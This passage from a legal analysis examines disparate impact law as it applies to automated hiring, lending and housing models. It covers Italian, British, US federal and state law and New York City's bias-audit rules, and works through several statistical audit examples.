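Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, so Zompì could not order it to stop. She ordered it to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000. In setting that sum, she considered that the company had applied the ranking systematically and throughout Italy. The unions received the money in their own right. Italian law let them sue over collective discrimination without naming a victim or proving that any rider was a member, so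 they did not need to have a class certified.

### Ishola and the one-off decision

British law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which the Equality Act 2010 defines in terms of a "provision, criterion or practice". The Court of Appeal considered the meaning of this phrase in *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020). Transport for London had dismissed Mr Ishola, a disabled employee, for medical incapacity. He argued that it had a practice of requiring him to return to work without properly investigating his grievances, according to Employment Cases Update's *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020). His claim was about the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, but the Act uses the same phrase to define indirect discrimination.

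He lost at every stage. The law firm Ward Hadaway notes that the employer normally investigated grievances promptly, so its handling of his was a one-off. Lady Justice Simler held that a practice shows how an employer generally treats similar cases, or how it would treat "a similar case" if one "occurred again" (main passages of the judgment quoted in Goudie 2020, *Disability Discrimination*). A single decision can therefore be a practice even if the employer has not yet applied it to anyone else, but it is not always one.

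By this test, using a fixed scoring model counts as a practice from the first applicant it scores, because it would treat the next similar applicant the same way. Using a model whose answers vary also counts if it consistently gives one kind of applicant worse odds.

A clerk's mix-up of two test results would be a one-off act rather than a practice under *Ishola* if the employer could show, as Transport for London did, that it normally handles such matters properly. A manager who asks a chatbot about one candidate on one occasion may not have a practice either, unless the manager would use the same instructions again.

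Simler also warned against turning unfair treatment of one person into a practice "by a process of abstraction". An applicant has to identify something the model would do to other people, such as deducting points for a career break, rather than just allege a practice of giving unfairly low scores. The applicant must then show that the identified practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

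### What counts as proof that a rule is general

The three legal systems look for different evidence:

| | Evidence that the rule is general | Evidence that it harms a group |
|---|---|---|
| US housing law | A policy of the defendant's, not just a single decision | Usually statistics that connect the policy with the disparity, though a complaint may rely on a predictable effect |
| Italian law, as applied to Deliveroo | The contract, the website and testimony about how the system worked | Facts that support a presumption of discrimination, with or without statistics |
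| British law after *Ishola* | An indication that the employer would treat a similar case the same way | A comparison with other people to whom the rule would apply, who can be hypothetical |

None of them sets a minimum number of victims, but the US reliance on statistics can have a similar effect. Suppose 15 White and 15 Black tenants apply to a landlord, and a score approves 12 of the White applicants and nine of the Black ones. The approval rates are 80% and 60%, but the gap is only 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If 100 such landlords had the same results, the gap in their combined results would be about 12 standard deviations.

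The tenants can fairly combine those results only if the landlords used the same formula and comparable minimum scores. Tenants in the United States may therefore be unable to show any disparity without proving that many landlords followed one rule. The Italian unions avoided this problem because Deliveroo's rules showed that a rider who went on strike during a booked session would get a lower reliability score.

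## Executive Order 14281 and the state laws: who can still bring a claim

Someone has to see the records of many landlords or employers to find out whether they all follow one rule. In the United States, federal agencies were well placed to demand those records. In April 2024, the agencies responsible for employment, credit and civil rights said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law covered automated systems. They warned that opaque models make it hard for anyone, sometimes even the developer, to know whether a system is fair. A year later, the president told agencies to stop giving priority to the legal theory that best fits such systems.

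### What the order can and cannot do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on 23 April 2025. It sets a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies must give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation that includes such liability, and the administration must review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on it. The attorney general must also repeal or amend the regulations that apply it under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

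A rejected applicant can still challenge a hiring model for disparate impact, but must do so without the EEOC's help. Executive Order 14281 can change how agencies use their staff, but it cannot amend a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee for education and the workforce, reminded the EEOC's chair in a letter. Title VII also lets workers and applicants sue, and Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) notes that the order leaves the case law on those claims unchanged.

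### What four federal agencies have done

The EEOC acted first on individual complaints, telling its field offices in a memo of 15 September 2025 to close every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of that month, as Seyfarth reports. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) adds that staff were to send "right to sue" letters by 31 October, after which workers had 90 days to go to court. Charges that also alleged disparate treatment stayed open, but staff were to investigate only the disparate treatment claim, according to the law firm Littler.

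A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the policy in *Cross v. EEOC*. She said Amazon's strict quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks. The EEOC closed her charge, and she sued the agency on 20 October 2025. Her complaint, which the National Law Review quotes, describes disparate impact as a tool for workers who lack enough evidence to prove intent. Most people rejected by a learned model also lack that evidence.

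Besides planning to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC has since withdrawn more of its older policy. In October 2026 it announced that it had voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. It has also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on workers' race and sex (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 8 December 2026).

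The Justice Department (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. This change has a greater effect than the EEOC's memo because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under such regulations. Only the government could enforce them, so once a department repeals its own, nobody can bring the claim. The department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII, by contrast, leaves private claims in place, though employers are likely to repeat its arguments in court, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

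The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more slowly. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the subject to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed to delete similar provisions from its Title VI regulations and allowed another 60 days for comments. Neither proposal had become a final rule when that period ended in October. Even if both become final, tenants can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act itself.

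Borrowers are in a weaker position. In a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. The bureau had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center notes that the rule reverses wording that dated from 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open the possibility that courts may disagree with the bureau. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims, so borrowers have no equivalent of *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities* to cite.

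### Why an applicant cannot easily replace an agency

Under Title VII, an EEOC commissioner can file a charge even if no victim has complained. The EEOC can then demand documents before it decides whether to sue. If it suspected that a hiring model was discriminating, it could ask the vendor which employers used each version, collect the scores and compare groups job by job.

An applicant, by contrast, must learn that a model assessed her, find out who supplied it, and then describe a plausible disparity in a complaint before she can demand any records. This is hard even in a well-publicised case. After more than three years, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* were still arguing about whose applications the software had scored.

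She also faces a filing deadline. Title VII usually gives people 180 days from the decision to file a charge, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. Someone turned down on 10 January would have until 6 November at the latest. If she learned from a newspaper in December that a biased model had rejected her, she would be too late unless a court excused the delay or another applicant's charge covered her claim.

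The order reduces enforcement less than the EEOC's powers suggest, because the agency brought few systemic suits of any kind even before it. The agency's best-known case about hiring software, against iTutorGroup, alleged an intentional age limit, and the order does not affect cases like that. The order matters most for models that nobody designed to discriminate. Few applicants have enough evidence to start a case about such a model, and the agency will no longer look for that evidence.

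### The argument that disparate impact leads to quotas

Supporters of the order argue, as the Office of Legal Counsel does, that the threat of liability pushes employers towards racial quotas. HUD makes the related point that organisations receiving its funds may not know a disparity exists until they investigate, so they have to pay for an analysis by race just to learn whether they are at risk.

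The quota argument is stronger for large scoring models than it was for paper tests, because almost any such model will show a gap sufficient for a prima facie case under *Jones*. A vendor might find it cheaper to adjust the model until the groups' totals match than to prove that the model predicts good work.

Defenders of disparate impact reply that showing a gap is only the first step in a case. The order criticizes what it calls a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, a phrase the Justice Department quotes, but an employer can keep a practice with a large disparity by proving business necessity. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and it bans race-based changes to test scores. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) says the main question is whether a screening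 tool measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to hiring technology.

This reply is right about what the statute demands, but it does not fully answer the concern about incentives, since a quiet adjustment may be cheaper than proving business necessity. Courts could reduce the pressure by ignoring trivial gaps, as *Waisome* allows. The order goes much further by also telling agencies to ignore a model that selects half as many women as men for no job-related reason.

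The Office would also require claimants to show from the start that the employer's practice, not "external factors", caused the disparity. SafeRent made a similar argument about the racial gap in credit. If courts excused every disparity that began outside the company, few learned models would legally count as the cause of one, and *Griggs* would be hard to explain.

The Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect employment law.

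### What state law covers

The order does not bind state legislatures, attorneys general or civil rights agencies. Fourteen attorneys general made this point in September 2026 in the State attorneys general's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which says that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful and that executive orders cannot change federal or state statutes. State laws differ mainly in whether they reach the vendor:

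| State | Who can be liable | Is proof of intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The employer, and a vendor acting as its agent | No |
| Illinois | The employer | No |
| New Jersey | The employer, landlord, lender or other covered organisation, and anyone who knowingly helps it | No, but a helper must know what it is assisting |
| Colorado (as enacted in 2024) | The developer and the deployer, each for its own lack of care | No |
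| Connecticut | Whoever is liable under existing discrimination law | It depends on the claim |

California gives applicants the clearest route to suing a vendor. The state's Civil Rights Council issued regulations on automated employment decisions, effective 1 October 2025, that define an employer's agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, even if software does some or all of the work. The California Supreme Court had already held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023) that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees. The federal statutes are less clear, and Judge Lin had to work out in *Mobley* whether they allow suits against vendors. In California, applicants must still show that the vendor took part in screening and did not merely supply a tool.

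The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. Those records could show which version of a model scored an applicant even after the vendor has replaced it. Testing for bias is not compulsory, but a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Careful testing can therefore support the employer's defence, but the applicant's case can be helped if the employer ignored a bad result.

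An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. An employer violates the Act if it uses artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal in a way that "has the effect" of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and must tell people when they use AI for these purposes. This notice could give an applicant the first clue that a model was involved.

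The Illinois clause covers recruitment and hiring, but it refers to discrimination against "employees" and requires notice to "an employee". Employers could argue that it excludes outside applicants, much as they do under the federal age statute. The argument is weaker in Illinois because a ban on biased recruitment would achieve very little if it protected only existing employees. The clause imposes duties on employers and does not mention vendors. It also does not spell out a business necessity defence, so courts will have to decide how far an employer can justify a disparity.

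In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a general rule on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers practices of every kind, including automated tools, in employment, housing, lending and other fields. An organisation can be liable for using a tool that someone else built. The vendor may also be liable, because the law forbids anyone to aid or abet discrimination, but the New Jersey Supreme Court has interpreted this to require knowing and substantial help. A vendor that sold a model without learning of its disparity would therefore have a good defence, but that defence would be weaker if the vendor saw the figures and kept supplying the same version.

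Colorado's 2024 AI statute required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Only the attorney general could enforce it, so a rejected applicant would still have had to sue under ordinary discrimination law. The legislature then postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 text shows how a state can divide responsibility between developers and deployers, but anyone assessing a current duty needs to check the later amendments.

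Connecticut's SB 5 reportedly prevents an employer from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Such a provision does not create a new basis for liability, so an applicant alleging disparate treatment must still prove intent, and one alleging disparate impact must still prove the disparity. The provision would usually add little to *Griggs*, but it could help against an employer that says it could not have discriminated because software made the decision.

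### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

State attorneys general can take on some of the enforcement that federal agencies have given up. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. Campbell alleged that Earnest's lending models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that the company had not adequately tested the models for disparate impact.

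One of the inputs was the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment record, but 3% of borrowers from the first graduate's college default and 12% from the second's. A model with this input can give the second graduate a lower score because of what other people did. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the input produces a racial gap even though race is not an input. Campbell also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants without a green card, which the company chose explicitly rather than a model learning it from data.

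Earnest agreed to test its models, set up written controls on its use of AI and report to the attorney general. An individual borrower would have struggled to win these changes, because a letter refusing a loan does not show how the lender weighted a college's default rate. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. It also covered only one lender, and investigating a vendor that supplied the same model to many lenders would need more staff and probably cooperation between several states.

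### Federal attempts to override state law

The April 2025 order also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the order required the attorney general to report on state laws that impose such liability.

The federal government would have difficulty showing that Title VII preempts state disparate impact laws on employment. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that it forbids. The Justice Department could argue that a state disparate impact law does this by pushing employers to make decisions based on race. But Title VII contains its own disparate impact provisions, so a state law with similar terms can hardly conflict with it on its face. The government would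 have a better case against a state that required employers to equalise selection rates regardless of the job's demands.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 the president signed another executive order, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's statute by name. This order cannot cancel a state law either, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid, or Congress has to override it.

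Laws written for AI are more exposed to such attacks than general discrimination laws. If Congress barred states from regulating AI models, the Illinois clause and Colorado's statute would be obvious targets. New Jersey's rule treats a scoring model like a strength test or a diploma requirement, so Congress would have to decide whether to also exempt software from rules that apply to every other way of choosing staff.

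## New York City's Local Law 144: what an audit measures and what it should look for

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use hiring software to obtain a yearly bias audit of it and publish the results, which could give rejected applicants some of the figures they usually lack. The law adds no new ban on discrimination. It took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July.

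### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that produces a simple output such as a score, category or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgement. DCWP's rule defines this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit.

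A computer must also have helped to choose the inputs and their weights, so the law would not cover a handwritten rule like iTutorGroup's alleged age limit. The job must be based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring, but only of people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. It probably doesn't cover Workday's Fetch feature when it searches past applicants for people who might suit another vacancy.

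### What the audit must contain

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores without selecting anyone, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must also state how many people had no recorded race or sex.

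Measuring at the median can mislead when an employer selects only a few people, because the same gap in average scores usually produces a lower impact ratio at a higher cutoff. A tool that passes the four-fifths rule at the median could fail it at the cutoff the employer uses.

The rule does not require a significance test either. In the city's example of an audit, a résumé tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, but the gap in selection rates is 2.6 standard deviations, which is enough for a prima facie case under *Jones*.

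The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not help with the age claims in *Mobley*. Its racial categories come from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has voted to stop collecting, so the city may have to write its own list.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

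The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without a valid audit counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit. Missing notices are separate violations. But an employer that publishes a very low impact ratio and keeps using the tool has complied with Local Law 144, because the law does not require employers to act on the results. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's human rights commission.

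### How several employers can share one audit

A vendor can give an auditor data from many employers, and an employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers may have used the tool for different kinds of jobs, so a single set of ratios can include a supermarket's cashiers and a bank's analysts. Even an employer with enough data for a separate audit may use the pooled one.

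Pooling data is sensible because a small employer may have too few applicants for an audit to detect a disparity. But the rule allows pooled figures to replace separate results, although they should only supplement them. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's example for apparently merging data across jobs and employers, which would hide disparities like those they found at individual pymetrics positions.

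### Compliance since 2023

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which were hard for applicants to make. The city asks them to name the tool, but someone who received no notice is unlikely to know its name. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department had not received many complaints. She added that it lacked expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to gain that expertise.

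The State Comptroller examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

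DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Neither review covered employers that had not published an audit.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor the yearly deadlines and to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department mostly waited for complaints and received few.

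Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about matters such as couriers' pay and employment agencies' fees, not hiring software. However, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff, had a new research and analytics division, and was paying attention to algorithmic decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warns other employers not to assume that little enforcement means low risk, because a structured review can find violations that individual complaints miss.

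### What an audit of a shared model should calculate

The city leaves auditors to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. They can therefore do much more than the required ratios. When several employers use one model, an audit should answer these questions:

| Question | Data | Calculation |
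|---|---|---|
| Does the total hide a disparity? | Every result, labelled by job, employer and group | Impact ratio for each job, each employer and everyone together |
| Does the cutoff matter? | Raw scores and each employer's cutoff | Impact ratio at the actual cutoff and at several nearby |
| Is the gap large, and could it be chance? | Applicants and selections in each group | Gap in percentage points, impact ratio and z, corrected for the number of tests |
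| Are people in two groups worse off? | Each applicant's race, sex and age band | Impact ratio for each combination |
| Does the trait itself change the result? | Copies of applications that differ in one trait | Pairs that favour each group, as a share of all pairs |
| Did everyone take the same test? | Log of versions, prompts, settings and cutoffs | Separate results for each version and configuration |
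| Do recruiters follow the score? | Files opened, overrides, interviews and hires | Interview rates just above and below the cutoff, and override rates by group |
| Do the same people fail everywhere? | A coded identity for each applicant, shared across employers | Observed rate of systemic rejection, compared with the baseline |
| Would another model do less harm? | Several candidate models and fresh applications | Accuracy and impact ratio of each model |

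### A worked example with three employers

Suppose a hotel chain, a supermarket and a bank all use the same model, supplied by one vendor, to score applicants from 0 to 100 for customer service jobs. The hotel chain and the supermarket recommend everyone who scores at least 50, while the bank requires 70.

| Employer | Cutoff | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
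|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | 50 | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Supermarket | 50 | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| Bank | 70 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| All three | – | 2,800 of 5,000 (56%) | 1,270 of 2,500 (51%) | 0.91 | 4.3 |

The pooled ratio of 0.91 passes the four-fifths rule, but the bank's own ratio falls well short. Under the city's rule, the bank could still publish the pooled ratio if it had contributed its data.

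The auditor has tested three employers, so the Benjamini–Hochberg correction applies. The auditor ranks the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. Only the bank's gap is significant. Its p-value is far below 0.017, while the hotel chain's is 0.12 and the supermarket's is 0.29.

The auditor can then use the stored scores to find out what would have happened at other cutoffs:

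| Impact ratio at a cutoff of | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Supermarket | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Bank | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The ratio falls similarly at every employer as the cutoff rises, so the bank's applicants are not unusual. The model separates the two groups mainly at high scores, and only the bank uses a high cutoff. If the bank's ratio had been about 0.60 at every cutoff while the others stayed near 1, the auditor would have looked for a cause specific to the bank's applicants or settings.

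The bank now has to justify both the model and the cutoff of 70. If it had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as White applicants, it would have recommended 80 more of them, and the Black applicants it rejected can argue that they all took the same test. Given *Ricci*, the bank should not lower the cutoff for the current applicants because of their race. It can review the cutoff before the next round, using evidence of what the job requires.

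The hotel chain and the supermarket have no adverse impact at their present cutoffs, and the bank's figures do not change that. But either would have adverse impact too if it became more selective, so each should check the ratio before raising its cutoff. Their small gaps could also become statistically significant as more people apply, since their combined z is already 1.9.

The vendor's model would produce a similar disparity for any of these customers at a cutoff of 70, so the vendor cannot dismiss the result as the bank's choice. It should warn all these customers and look for a version of the model with a smaller gap at high scores. Whether the vendor is also liable to the bank's applicants depends on the law that applies and, under the reasoning in *Mobley*, on how far the bank delegated its decisions to the software.

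### Small groups and changing models

A model's results can look fair by race and by sex but unfair for combinations of the two. Suppose a model recommends 300 of 500 White men, 200 of 500 White women, 200 of 500 Black men and 300 of 500 Black women. It recommends half of each race and half of each sex, yet White women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.67. An audit under the city's rule would reveal this because the rule requires impact ratios for combinations of race and sex, which is one of its strengths.

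Impact ratios are unstable when groups are small. In another of the city's examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median for "culture fit", compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. One more Asian woman above the median would raise it to 0.44. The auditor should therefore report the range of ratios that the data could plausibly support, and not treat every low ratio as proof of bias.

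Paired tests need each employer's real prompt and settings, and repeated runs if the model's answers vary. A bad impact ratio still matters when the paired tests have good results, because it may come from other inputs.

The city requires a new audit every year but does not specify how much a vendor may change a model before it counts as a different tool. An employer might keep citing a January audit after the vendor replaced the model in March. To prevent this, the vendor could run the old and new versions on the same stored applications before each update and count how many recommendations change in each group. A large or uneven change would call for a new audit.

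### Decisions after the score

Recruiters can widen or narrow a gap in the model's scores. If they advance 5% of the White applicants whom the model rejects but only 1% of the Black applicants it rejects, an audit of the scores alone will miss part of the disparity. Recruiters' records also help show whether Local Law 144 applies. An employer that interviews 30% of applicants just above the cutoff and 1% of those just below will struggle to argue that the score carries no more weight than any other factor.

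Only the vendor, or an agency with access to the vendor's records, can follow one applicant across several employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records, because federal workforce reports contain only anonymous totals. The audit should compare rates of systemic rejection across groups defined by race, sex and age, which the pymetrics study did not do. As with the pymetrics data, a systemic rejection rate above the baseline would not by itself prove that the vendor was responsible.

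A developer searching for a less discriminatory model needs to keep a written record of which versions it compared, how it measured performance and why it chose the one it did. It should test each version at the cutoffs employers actually use, because two versions that look equally fair at a cutoff of 50 may differ greatly at 70.

### Missing data and vendor contracts

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and New York forbids auditors to infer either. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use other employers' data or test data, but neither shows how the tool treated that employer's own applicants.

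An auditor can check whether applicants who stated their race are typical by comparing their recommendation rate with that of applicants who did not. If the model recommended 55% of the first group and 40% of the second, the first group is not typical, and the auditor should treat the impact ratios with caution. Employers can reduce the problem by asking for race, sex and age band on a separate form, explaining why, and keeping the answers away from the model and the recruiters.

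The vendor usually holds the scores, but the city makes the employer responsible for the audit. An employer therefore needs a contract that entitles it to get its own results, to be told about updates, and to have its auditor rerun the model. A vendor can reasonably refuse to show one customer another's data, but it can still let an auditor see all the data and give each employer its own figures alongside the pooled ones.

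### The fear of creating evidence

A careful audit may give applicants the evidence they need to sue. DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers confidentially review their existing audits, and Workday has already used legal privilege to keep its bias tests from the plaintiffs in *Mobley*. But a company that keeps its tests secret generally cannot also rely on them to prove that it was careful.

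Local Law 144 makes this fear worse for employers that comply. They must publish even poor results, while an employer that decides its tool is not covered publishes nothing and risks a modest fine. In research on vendors, Bommasani and colleagues similarly worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

Lawmakers could prevent test results from being used against companies that test their models. But a broad protection would deprive applicants of the best evidence of harm and let employers keep using models they knew were biased. It would be better to protect an employer only for a short period while it fixed the problem, and to still allow claims for past harm. Stronger penalties for failing to audit would also give employers more reason to test.

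### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

New York's rule bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor can arrange the audit of its own product. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to choose the acceptable method that makes the tool look best, such as reporting only the pooled ratio.

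A fixed list of calculations would leave less room for this. The city could also assign auditors at random from an approved list, or have a second auditor repeat a sample of audits using the original data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give independent researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms. Researchers who do not depend on the vendor for fees could then test whether its audits had missed anything.

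### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act also covers targeted job advertising, which Local Law 144 leaves out. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, examine its training data for possible bias, document how it works, and build in automatic logs and human oversight. Employers must monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are using it.

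These duties are much broader than New York's, but the Act sets no impact ratio and does not require the developer of a hiring system to use an outside auditor. The developer normally assesses its own compliance. The Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. The EU has since moved to postpone them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027, so companies should check the amended text before relying on the earlier date.
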